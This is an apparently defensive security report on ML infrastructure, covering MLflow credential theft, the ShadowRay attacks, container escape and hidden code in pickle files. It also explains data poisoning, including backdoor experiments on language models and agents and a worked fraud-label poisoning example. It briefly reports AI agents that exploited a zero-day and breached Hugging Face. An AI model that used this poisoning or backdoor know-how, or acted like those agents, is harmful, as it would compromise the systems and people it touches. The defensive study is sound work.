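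GitHub rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 in the official record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026). An attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and the damage can spread beyond MLflow to other systems. GitHub rates the loss of confidentiality as high but the loss of integrity as low. The integrity rating may be too low for a machine-learning pipeline, because a severity score cannot reflect the permissions that a particular customer has given the machine. If the stolen credentials allow writing to the registry, the thief can replace the fraud model.

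The developers had already been warned. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) noted that MLflow had no built-in login and that testers could download models from open servers remotely. In May 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) described an earlier flaw in the same webhook function. Versions before 3.9.0 did not check the address, though an attacker needed an account to exploit this. Version 3.10.0 added protection against such requests, but the August attackers could bypass it. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw. A revised description from the security company Rapid7 (2026) narrows the affected versions to those from 3.3.0 onwards and adds that an attacker needs valid credentials if the owner has switched on MLflow's own password protection, which was by then available as an option.

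The security company watchTowr runs honeypots, decoy machines that record what attackers try. It said attackers were scanning for open MLflow servers within hours of the CVE's assignment and were taking cloud credentials and secrets (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). watchTowr named no victims in the statement, so the number of companies that lost credentials is unknown.

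"Within hours" also depends on the starting point. According to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), the flaw became public on 2 August, 15 days before the CVE. Anyone who followed MLflow's own announcements therefore had a two-week head start on patching or exploiting it.

According to The Drop Times' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials*, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August and gave federal agencies until 2 September to fix it. Under the patch-ranking rules in the previous section, the deadline was two weeks because CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack but would gain only partial control. An agency that patched on the deadline would have run a vulnerable server for 16 days after the first attacks. For a flaw like this, the bank needs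 protection that works before the patch arrives.

### Which controls would have stopped the attack

Five ordinary cloud controls each break the chain at a different point.

| Step in the attack | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds the server on the internet | Network isolation: the server has only a private address | An intruder who is already inside the network can reach it |
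| The attacker uses the webhook test | Authentication: MLflow requires a login | A stolen or shared password still works |
| MLflow contacts the attacker's server and follows the redirect | Outbound filtering: the machine can contact only approved addresses | The trick with the web name does not need this step |
| MLflow gets credentials from the metadata service | Hardened metadata access: the service demands more than a plain request | An attacker who can run programs on the machine can meet the demand |
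| The attacker uses the credentials | Narrow role: the credentials open very little | The attacker gets whatever the role does allow |

Amazon's older metadata service answers any simple request. The newer version requires a program to obtain a session token with a different type of request and attach that token to its next request. An attacker who can only choose the address MLflow contacts cannot do either. Google's and Microsoft's services similarly require a special header, a labelled line that the sending program has to add. The bank can require the newer version on all its Amazon machines, but it should first check for old software that still depends on the simple requests.

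Outbound filtering is the weakest of the five here. A network filter can block the connection to the attacker's server, but it may not detect the request to the metadata service, which does not leave through the ordinary network. Amazon's standard firewall rules do not cover that traffic either. To stop the trick with the web name, the bank would need a rule on the machine itself that lets only certain programs contact the metadata service.

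The bank's MLflow server needs to read and write model files in one storage folder. If its role allows only that, a thief gets the models and could replace one, though a signature check at deployment should catch the replacement. If someone gave the server administrator rights to save time, the thief also gets the payment records. Network isolation and a login are the easiest protections to start with, since either would have kept strangers away from the webhook test even if no one knew about the flaw.

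Attackers also exploited other AI tools besides MLflow. In September 2026, CISA's new entries included exploited flaws in LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, and Kestra, which schedules data jobs, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The same month, Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through a flaw that let strangers run code without logging in. In November, AI agents exploited a flaw that had no patch yet in MONAI Label, which hospitals and researchers use to label medical images, and gained full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

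### ShadowRay: an open door by design

A patch eventually closed the MLflow flaw. Ray was also attacked, but its developers did not regard the problem as a flaw. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a group of machines, called a cluster. When a data scientist submits a job, Ray runs it on whichever machines are free. It is designed to run any code it receives, and it did not check who was sending the job.

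In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the missing check on jobs, because users were supposed to run Ray only in a safe network, according to its documentation. It acknowledged the check was missing and planned to add one later. The public vulnerability list marked the entry as "disputed", and many scanning tools skip entries with that mark. However, following some of the official setup instructions made Ray's control panel listen on all network connections, which could expose it to the internet.

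In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, reported that attackers had been exploiting this weakness for at least seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, before the researchers' disclosure. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them running cryptocurrency miners for the attackers.

Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights. Oligo found that they contained database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It also found Hugging Face tokens, which would have let an attacker overwrite models the victim had published on that public model-sharing site. Oligo saw evidence that attackers had stolen password files, but for most of the other items it described what an attacker could do, which is weaker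 evidence than a record of theft.

Some later papers misreport the scale of the losses. Patel and colleagues write that the attackers stole more than $1 billion worth of data. Oligo's estimate was "almost a billion USD" for the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised", and it did not put a price on any data. At the highest rental price Oligo quotes, $858,480 a year per machine, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. That number is possible across hundreds of clusters with many machines each, but it assumes a lot of top-priced hardware. The victims' actual losses are unknown.

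*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that may have been running since September 2024. The attackers sent a job to an open control panel and used Ray's own scheduler to run it on every machine in the cluster, so they did not need a second flaw to spread. Their program also searched for Amazon credentials, and they used the detailed error messages in Ray's job logs to correct their code. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the comments in that code that a language model had written much of it.

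To avoid notice, the attackers used only about 60% of the processors. On one machine with high-end GPUs, Ray's dashboard showed 0% use while the mining program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Infected machines downloaded the latest version of the attackers' software from GitLab every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and the attackers moved to GitHub within days.

Patch management was little help to Ray's users because no fixed version existed. By the second campaign, the main vulnerability databases listed the problem, so a scanner could report that Ray was present, but someone still had to check whether outsiders could reach the control panel. The bank would also do better to measure chip use from its cloud bill or the chips' own counters than from Ray's display, which an intruder in the cluster may be able to falsify.

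### When the barrier between customers fails

The bank could have prevented both the MLflow and the Ray attacks with its own settings. It has far less control over the barrier between its programs and those of the provider's other customers. Graphics processors are expensive, so providers often divide a machine among several customers and put each customer's programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and partly isolates it from other programs, but all containers on a machine share the core of one operating system.

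In July 2025 the security company Wiz published a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that let customers escape such containers. It was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many AI cloud services use to give containers access to a machine's graphics processors. While a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full rights on the host machine. The helper accepted some settings from the container, including one that names a file of code to load first. Wiz showed that, with only three lines in the file that builds the container, a customer could add a harmful file, name it in that setting, and have the helper run it outside the container.

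On a shared machine, this customer could have read or changed other customers' data and models. Wiz presented the flaw as a research result and did not report a theft. NVIDIA released a fixed version, but on a managed platform only the provider can install it. The bank can ask how quickly the provider installed the fix, pay for machines that it does not share, or use hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing.

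### How many AI services are open to the internet

Several groups have counted publicly accessible AI services, and their results differ widely. *InferD* cites an academic study of 320,102 public language-model services running on 15 different programs, many of which had neither a login nor encrypted connections. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a much lower count from September 2026 by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections. Its researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may check a key at a later step, so fewer than 98% may be fully open.

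The disagreement remains even when the researchers count the same program. Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own machine, has been a frequent subject:

- LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open servers in February 2026.
- The blogger insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found about 25,000 in April with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet.
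- The security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.
- The security company Cyera put the number above 300,000 in May. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) passed on that figure in a government warning but did not make its own count.

The highest figure is more than 24 times the lowest. Growth cannot explain this, since the April count was far below the May count. The researchers probably differ in how long they scan, which parts of the internet they cover, and whether they include servers that respond but reject requests to do work.

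Decoys inflate the totals too. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, over half of the apparent Ollama servers were on one of Amazon's networks, and many of these looked suspicious because a single machine seemed to offer many unrelated services. Lumelsky and Elbaz's count of over 200,000 exposed Ray servers also includes some that they recognised as honeypots. These figures show that exposed AI servers are common, but the counts are too inconsistent to measure a trend.

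The consequences of exposure also vary. SentinelOne and Censys found that 48% of the Ollama servers supported tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other programs, so a stranger who reaches one of these servers may be able to do more than generate free text. Most of the counts cover language models and are of little use to the bank for assessing tools such as MLflow, for which the 2024 survey reports just over 800 open servers on Shodan.

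Ollama's defaults help explain the exposure. The program accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting, but following its instructions for sharing it among several users opens it to the whole network. Users have repeatedly asked for a built-in login, but Ollama's founder turned this down in 2024 and recommended putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check passwords. LeakIX says this works but "nobody does it", which is an exaggeration, since a scan for open servers will not find the people who followed the advice.

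### Roles and credentials for training jobs

The MLflow and Ray attackers both gained most from machines that had more rights than their work required. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the rights its task requires. The bank could divide the nightly sequence among four roles.

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning job | Raw payments and disputes | Cleaned training table |
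| Training job | Cleaned training table | New versions in the model registry |
| Release job | Model registry and test scores | The record of which version is live |
| Scoring service | The live model | Its own log |

With this division, an intruder in the training job can add a bad model to the registry but cannot deploy it. The release job must first accept the model, and it can run tests that the training job cannot change. None of the four can delete old versions, so the bank can always go back to one.

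The main difficulty is that teams often run all these steps through one tool. If a scheduler or a Ray cluster has a single role for everything, that role needs the rights of all four jobs, and any one job can use them. Notebooks are harder still because data scientists don't know in advance which data will be useful, so they ask for access to nearly all of it. The bank can give them a separate cloud account with masked customer details and no access to the live registry, though some fraud patterns will be harder to find in masked data.

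Roles also do not check content, so the training job's permissions allow it to read a table full of false disputes and save the resulting distorted model.

Credentials matter as much as the roles they give access to. A key pasted into a notebook may work for years. With workload identity, the platform running a job confirms the job's identity to the cloud provider, which issues credentials that expire after perhaps an hour. Nobody has to store a key, and any credentials left in an old log will have expired.

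Short lifetimes would not have stopped the MLflow attack, because the credentials that metadata services issue are already temporary. An attacker could request new ones as long as the server stayed open. An hour is also plenty of time to copy a model. Training jobs that run for days have to renew their credentials automatically, and an intruder inside the job can do the same. Many outside services still rely on long-lived tokens, which is why Oligo found so many of them on the Ray clusters. The bank should keep these tokens in a dedicated secrets store, limit what each one can do, and revoke them all after a break-in.

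### Private networks

The bank can put its training machines on a private network with no route from the internet and connect them to storage through the provider's internal links. Staff then reach MLflow through a company login. This would have kept out the scanners of August 2026 and the Ray attackers.

Machine-learning teams often find it hard to work on a network that restricts outbound connections, because they depend on downloads. A data scientist who cannot install a package or fetch a public model will ask for an exception, which may well allow connections to any address. The usual solution is an internal mirror, a company-run copy of approved packages and models. Someone has to approve new items quickly, or people will work around the mirror.

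A private network also does little against an attacker who is already inside. According to the 2024 survey, many MLflow servers sit on internal networks where such an attacker could reach them. Training across several machines makes this worse, because the machines exchange data constantly and teams tend to allow all traffic between them. In the second Ray campaign, the attackers spread through the connections that the cluster needed for its normal work. The bank therefore needs logins on internal tools as well, and separate clusters for experiments and for the live fraud model.

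### Kubernetes settings

Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts them on a group of machines, restarts them when they fail and connects them to each other. Teams describe the setup they want in configuration files, where a single line can give a container control of its host machine. A careful configuration for a training job runs the container without administrator rights, prevents it from gaining further rights and gives it its own identity. Network policies, kept in separate files, limit which containers can communicate with each other. Oligo found that the component that manages Ray on Kubernetes ran with administrator permissions, so whoever controlled it could also take over unrelated programs.

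Mistakes in Kubernetes configuration files are common, and teams are slow to fix the ones that affect security. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) ran three scanning tools on 10,000 configuration files from public GitHub projects and found 14,375 distinct faults. The tools rated only 1.54% of them, about 220, as highly severe. Between the early and stable versions of 73 projects, developers fixed 55% of the faults in resource limits and health checks but only 16% of those in access and privileges. Excessive privileges are easier to miss because they cause no trouble until an attacker uses them, whereas a missing memory limit can crash a program.

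The study covers software in general, and public files may be worse or better than the ones companies run. Machine-learning clusters are probably harder to secure. The software that manages their graphics processors needs deep access to each machine, so some containers are always highly privileged. Notebooks need to install packages and write files, which conflicts with the advice to make a container's files read-only. The bank can allow these exceptions for named components and keep the strict settings everywhere else.

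Language models may speed up the repairs. Ghorab and colleagues gave several models the faulty files with an explanation of each fault, and used a rule-based program to correct formatting errors. The best model, GPT-5.4, removed 98.6% of the faults and introduced 79 new ones. A repair counted as successful if the file was valid and the scanners no longer reported a problem. The researchers did not run the repaired files, so a team would still have to check that its training job starts.

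### Posture scanning

The bank's settings change every day, and nobody can review them all by hand. Cloud security posture management, or posture scanning, automates the review. The scanner connects to the cloud account with read-only rights, lists every machine, storage folder, role and network rule, and compares them with a set of policies. It can report that the payment records are publicly readable, that a machine still uses the old metadata service, or that a role has rights it has not used for three months. Better products combine such findings, because an open port on a machine that can also read all payment records is more urgent than either problem alone.

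This would have found most of the conditions that made the MLflow attack so damaging, but perhaps not the missing login. A scanner of cloud settings detects that a machine has an open port. But the password requirement is set inside MLflow, so the scanner has to send the server a request to check whether it requires one. The same applies to Ray's control panel.

Scans can also miss machines that run only briefly. A team may rent 50 machines for a training run at night and return them before the next scan. The bank can address this by checking configuration files before any machine starts, and by setting the cloud to block machines that break the rules, such as those with a public address.

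Scanners also don't account for how the pipeline uses data. A typical scanner ranks the folder of fraud labels low because it is small and contains no card numbers, even though the labels influence the next model. The bank has to tag such folders itself, using the threat model's list of assets. Scanners also cover only the accounts that the bank has connected to them. If a data scientist runs an experiment on a machine rented with a company credit card, the bank is more likely to find it through expense claims than through a scanner.

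## Training data and automatic retraining

Cloud roles keep outsiders from accessing the bank's training table, but outsiders still generate the payments and disputes recorded in it. The training program cannot distinguish false labels from true ones, so if enough suspicious payments are labeled "honest", the new model will approve similar payments. Planting such labels is a form of data poisoning, and continuous training lets an attacker try again every night.

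### Lower accuracy, backdoors and skewing

The crudest form of poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly flipped 5% of the labels on insurance claims. The model's recall, the share of frauds it caught, fell from 88% to 47%. Language model developers can measure similar damage by testing how well a model predicts ordinary text, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) does for different shares of corrupted data. Anyone who tests a model against correct labels or clean text should notice a large drop.

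A backdoor is harder to notice because the model performs normally until a trigger appears. At the bank, the trigger might be a payment of exactly $41.37 at a petrol station. An ordinary test set contains hardly any such payments, so the model passes.

An attacker can skew a model through feedback without a secret trigger. Supplying plausible examples night after night gradually moves the line between "refuse" and "approve", which benefits anyone whose payments resemble the attacker's.

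### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker's ability to poison a language model depends much more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage. Large models train on so much text that planting even 0.1% would be unrealistic.

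For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

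The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

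Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though in a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment did not test how an attacker would get them there. The figure of 250 documents does not apply to a fraud model, which learns from rows of payments.

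### Follow-ups from 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters, so an attempt would succeed on 0.13% of pages overall. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting them on real websites.

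In the October paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's scores on ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

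That attack took roughly 500,000 documents, though. In the one training run that used 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts. Training a model to take harmful actions may therefore require far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish.

The two papers report opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues taught models to prefer one company to another, and later training removed more of this bias from larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible explanation is that a mild preference fades more easily than a fixed command. Neither team trained models close in size to today's leading ones.

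### Feedback at an Italian bank

Researchers have studied fraud models less, and they disagree on how serious a threat poisoning is. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that poisoning is impractical because banks process so many transactions each day that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough to affect training.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated attack on a bank's fraud detector, using about 471,000 real transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts and built an imitation of the detector to test frauds in advance. Because bank staff usually review only the transfers the detector flags, any fraud that the real detector accepted entered the next training set as legitimate. The attacker then tried larger amounts.

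Without knowing how the detector worked, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €349,876 in eight weeks, depending on the type of model and the attacker's strategy. The detector eventually protected most of the victims, but often too late. The false entries were only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions, which weakens the argument that a large volume of data dilutes poisoning. However, the same transfers evaded the current model and corrupted the next one, so retraining caused only part of the losses.

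### A few hundred false labels a night

A worked example shows how so few entries can matter. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections handles a million payments a day, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and trains each night's model from scratch on the last 30 days. One suspicious pattern is a large, late-night gift-card purchase from a shop the customer has never used. On a normal day, 200 payments fit this pattern, and 140 of them are fraudulent. For simplicity, suppose the model scores these payments by the share labelled as fraud in its training data, which is 4,200 / 6,000 = 0.70. The bank refuses any payment that scores above 0.5, then texts the customer to ask whether the payment was theirs. If the customer says yes, the bank labels the payment "honest".

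Attackers who have taken over several hundred accounts and the phone numbers linked to them try 300 such purchases a night and answer "yes" each time. After n nights, the score is 4,200 / (6,000 + 300n).

| Nights of attack | False labels in the training data | Score for the pattern | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.58 | Refuse |
| 7 | 2,100 | 0.52 | Refuse |
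| 8 | 2,400 | 0.50 | Approve |
| 30 | 9,000 | 0.28 | Approve |

By the eighth night, the attackers have mislabelled 0.008% of the training data. The other 30 million payments offer little protection because only the few thousand that resemble the mislabelled payments counteract the false labels.

The bank tests every new model on a million older payments whose labels have settled. These include 10,000 gift-card purchases, 200 of them fraudulent.

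| Measure | Model from night 7 | Model from night 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all payments | 99.72% | 99.71% |
| Fraud caught, all payments | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy, gift cards | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Fraud caught, gift cards | 80% | 10% |

Total accuracy hardly changes. The new model misses 140 more frauds but refuses 60 fewer honest customers, and both numbers are tiny compared with a million payments. A program that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate, better than either model.

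Blocking any model whose share of fraud caught drops by more than ten points in any merchant category would stop the release on night 8. Checking each category's accuracy probably would not, because accuracy falls by less than a point. If a category has only ten frauds in the test set, one extra miss lowers the share caught by ten points, so a team that divides its payments too finely will get false alarms most nights. If the bank tested on last night's payments instead of older ones, the attackers' purchases would count as honest, and the model would be scored as correct for approving them.

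### Controls on sources, access and changes

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies do not appear to have replaced it.

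They advise organisations to take data from trusted sources where possible. A source allowlist names the permitted suppliers and websites and keeps out data from anyone else. It doesn't stop bad data from an approved source, and the bank has to approve its own customers as a source. Websites can also change hands. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses and put up different pictures. NSA puts the cost of buying enough addresses for an effective attack at about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Quality filters don't solve the problem either. In Graf and colleagues' test, planted comments passed the filters nearly as often as genuine ones (5.5% against 7.2%).

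Access control on the data store stops an intruder or a careless employee from editing the training table. NSA adds that whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version, so that each edit can be traced to a person. The gift-card attackers don't need access to the table, because they use the payment system and the text messages as any customer would, and the bank's own programs write the false labels.

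The bank can also compute a hash of each night's table, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Before training starts, the job recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match the stored one. This catches edits made after the first hash was computed. The same check catches pictures replaced at an expired web address, if the dataset's makers published hashes of the originals. The bank should store the hashes where people who can edit the data cannot change them. Otherwise, an intruder could change both the data and its hash.

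A matching hash proves that the data has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the data was clean at the time. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to remove them. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash computed from the poisoned copy would still match in later checks, as would the hash of a payment table full of false labels.

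Versioning keeps the old tables, and a lineage record lists which table, code and settings produced each model. NSA recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. The record can reveal a model trained on an unapproved table. It will not reveal the gift-card attack, because every entry is correct, but the bank will need it afterwards to identify the affected models.

### Checks on the data itself

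A schema check confirms that every column is present and holds plausible values. It catches a broken data feed, such as one that has switched from dollars to cents, but misses a false label because the label is still a valid value. A distribution check compares today's data with normal data. Three hundred extra purchases are only 3% of the day's gift-card sales, which could be ordinary variation. They raise the daily count within the suspicious pattern from 200 to 500, but to notice this, the bank would have to be monitoring that pattern among thousands of others.

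As a rule of thumb, NSA considers slow changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but attackers who know the rule can start with 30 purchases a night and gradually add more. Filters that remove unusual records have a similar weakness. Paladini and colleagues found that such a filter brought no significant improvement because their attacker copied each victim's normal habits.

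They had more success training on artificial frauds. They altered genuine transfers the way an attacker might, kept the ones the model missed, and added them to the training data with the label "fraud". This almost completely stopped the attack on one type of model when the attacker didn't know the system. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and financial losses with one type were sometimes higher than before. Combining several such defences is difficult. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined 35 published defences against various attacks and got 11 working in a common pipeline. Some interfered with each other, and the results depended partly on the order in which they ran.

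In a label audit, staff themselves investigate a sample of labels. A random sample of 1,000 from one day's million payments has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the attackers' 300. The bank would do better to sample payments that the model scored as risky but customers confirmed as honest. Within the gift-card pattern, five out of six of these confirmations are false. Staff must contact the customer through something other than the phone number on the account, because the attackers control that number. This kind of audit would miss a backdoor built from payments that never looked risky.

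### Quarantine and a clean reference set

Quarantine means holding new data back until customers have had time to dispute false labels. Suppose 90% of the real account holders notice the gift-card purchases within 30 days and dispute them. If the bank waits that long before training, only 30 of each night's 300 purchases keep their false labels, and the other 270 enter the data as fraud. The score then rises to (4,200 + 8,100) / (6,000 + 9,000), or 0.82, and the bank goes on refusing the purchases. If the attackers opened the accounts themselves under false names, no customer will dispute the purchases, so the delay won't correct the labels. The delay also keeps examples of new kinds of fraud out of training for a month.

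Retraining less often does not have the same effect as waiting for correct labels. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining, because the accepted frauds kept their false labels either way.

A team might also use the waiting period to train a trial model on the new batch alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. The researchers trained a program to read handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When shown a 5, 6, 8 or 9 with a patch, the program answered "7" in only 9.8% of cases. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They explain that the first program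 could have linked the false labels to the digits' shapes, while the added images left the patch as the only feature that accounted for those labels.

The bank should therefore test a new batch mixed with the data it will join. The result also weakens NSA's suggestion to add clean data so that it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" the poison. Extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and here it made the backdoor stronger.

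The last control is a clean reference set of payments that investigators have confirmed one by one, stored where the training job cannot write. Every new model has to perform well on it in each category, and the bank should compare its results with those of both yesterday's model and a fixed older one. In the gift-card attack, no single night moves the score by more than 0.04, but a comparison with last month's model shows the full decline. Testing on the reference set will not reveal a backdoor unless the set contains the trigger. The set also goes out of date, and investigators who refresh it with recent payments have to keep the attackers' purchases out.

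### Recovering from poisoned data

Suppose a customer complains on night 20 and the bank discovers the false labels. The lineage record shows which tables contain them and which models used those tables. Other models probably used them besides the fraud model. For example, a model that sets credit limits may learn from the same payments. The team also has to check for copies in test sets and data scientists' notebooks.

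Next, to recover safely, the bank restores the last model from before the attack. The night 7 model still blocks the gift-card purchases, but it was already trained on 2,100 false labels. The restored model is nearly three weeks old, so its training data doesn't include anything other fraudsters have tried since. Until a new model is ready, the bank can add a hand-written rule that sends late-night gift-card purchases to staff.

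Retraining requires corrected data. Once the false labels are fixed, the attackers' purchases become useful examples of fraud. But from night 8 onwards the poisoned model also approved other criminals' payments, and some of those victims have not complained yet. The bank has to review more of the labels from that period or leave the affected payments out of the training data.

Because the bank trains from scratch each night, it can have a clean model within a day of correcting the table. If each model started from the previous night's weights instead, the false labels could still affect the model after the team had deleted them, and the team would have to restart from a version from before the attack.

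The bank cannot subtract the false labels from the finished model. In the small model from the first section, retraining changed a weight from 1.8 to 0.3, but no part of that 0.3 can be assigned to a particular payment, because every payment influenced it and each one's effect depended on the others. Removing an example's influence exactly generally requires training again without it, which takes little computation for a fraud model but an enormous amount for a large language model. Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned web data may force developers to retrain from scratch.

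Further training on clean data costs less but is unreliable. It gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a full course of it. Developers who don't know the trigger also cannot directly confirm that the backdoor is gone, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one on every ordinary test.

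## Model files: hidden code, scanning, signing and bills of materials

The bank's data scientists downloaded the small language model from a public website as a folder of files, and loading such files can run a program that someone has hidden in them. The program gets the same rights as the data scientist who loads the model, which may include access to cloud credentials. An intruder could also tamper with the fraud model, which the bank trains itself, by replacing its file after the nightly training job and before the scoring service loads it.

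### Why loading a model can run a program

When training ends, the weights exist only in the computer's memory, so the team has to save them to a file. Python, the language most machine-learning teams use, has a built-in format for this called pickle. A pickle file holds the weights and instructions for rebuilding the model. Python carries out these instructions when someone loads the file.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out three kinds of pickle instruction that matter for security: those that import a function from software on the user's machine, call a function, or change an existing object. Legitimate model files need these instructions too. A typical file imports a function that arranges numbers in a grid and calls it on the stored weights. But pickle does not restrict which functions a file may import, so an attacker can pick one that runs operating-system commands.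 The same file can then build a working model, so the user notices nothing.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this danger to 2011. It also reports that attackers have used Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, to publish pickle models that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control of the victim's machine.

Pickle remains common because it can save almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks, relies on it. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories (online folders for a model's files) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file, according to Kellas and colleagues. Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because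 the first includes older models, but together they suggest that most publishers of new models have moved to other formats while many people still download older models that use pickle.

### Models that come with their own code

Some models include code more openly. When researchers invent a new kind of neural network, the usual software can't run it, so they publish Python files along with the weights. A user of transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, allows this code to run by turning on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads the code and runs it with all the user's permissions, so a malicious publisher doesn't need pickle.

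Attackers also simply ask people to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a real OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. Its loader script installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May 2026, but downloading the repository did not infect a machine unless the victim also ran the script.

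Datasets can carry attacks too. In July 2026, an AI agent breached Hugging Face's own systems by using a malicious dataset to exploit two ways of running code in the company's data-processing pipeline. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said the agent ran on its models, with safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. A site that stores models for millions of users is therefore a target itself, and users need a way to check files that does not depend on the site.

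### Custom code on five platforms

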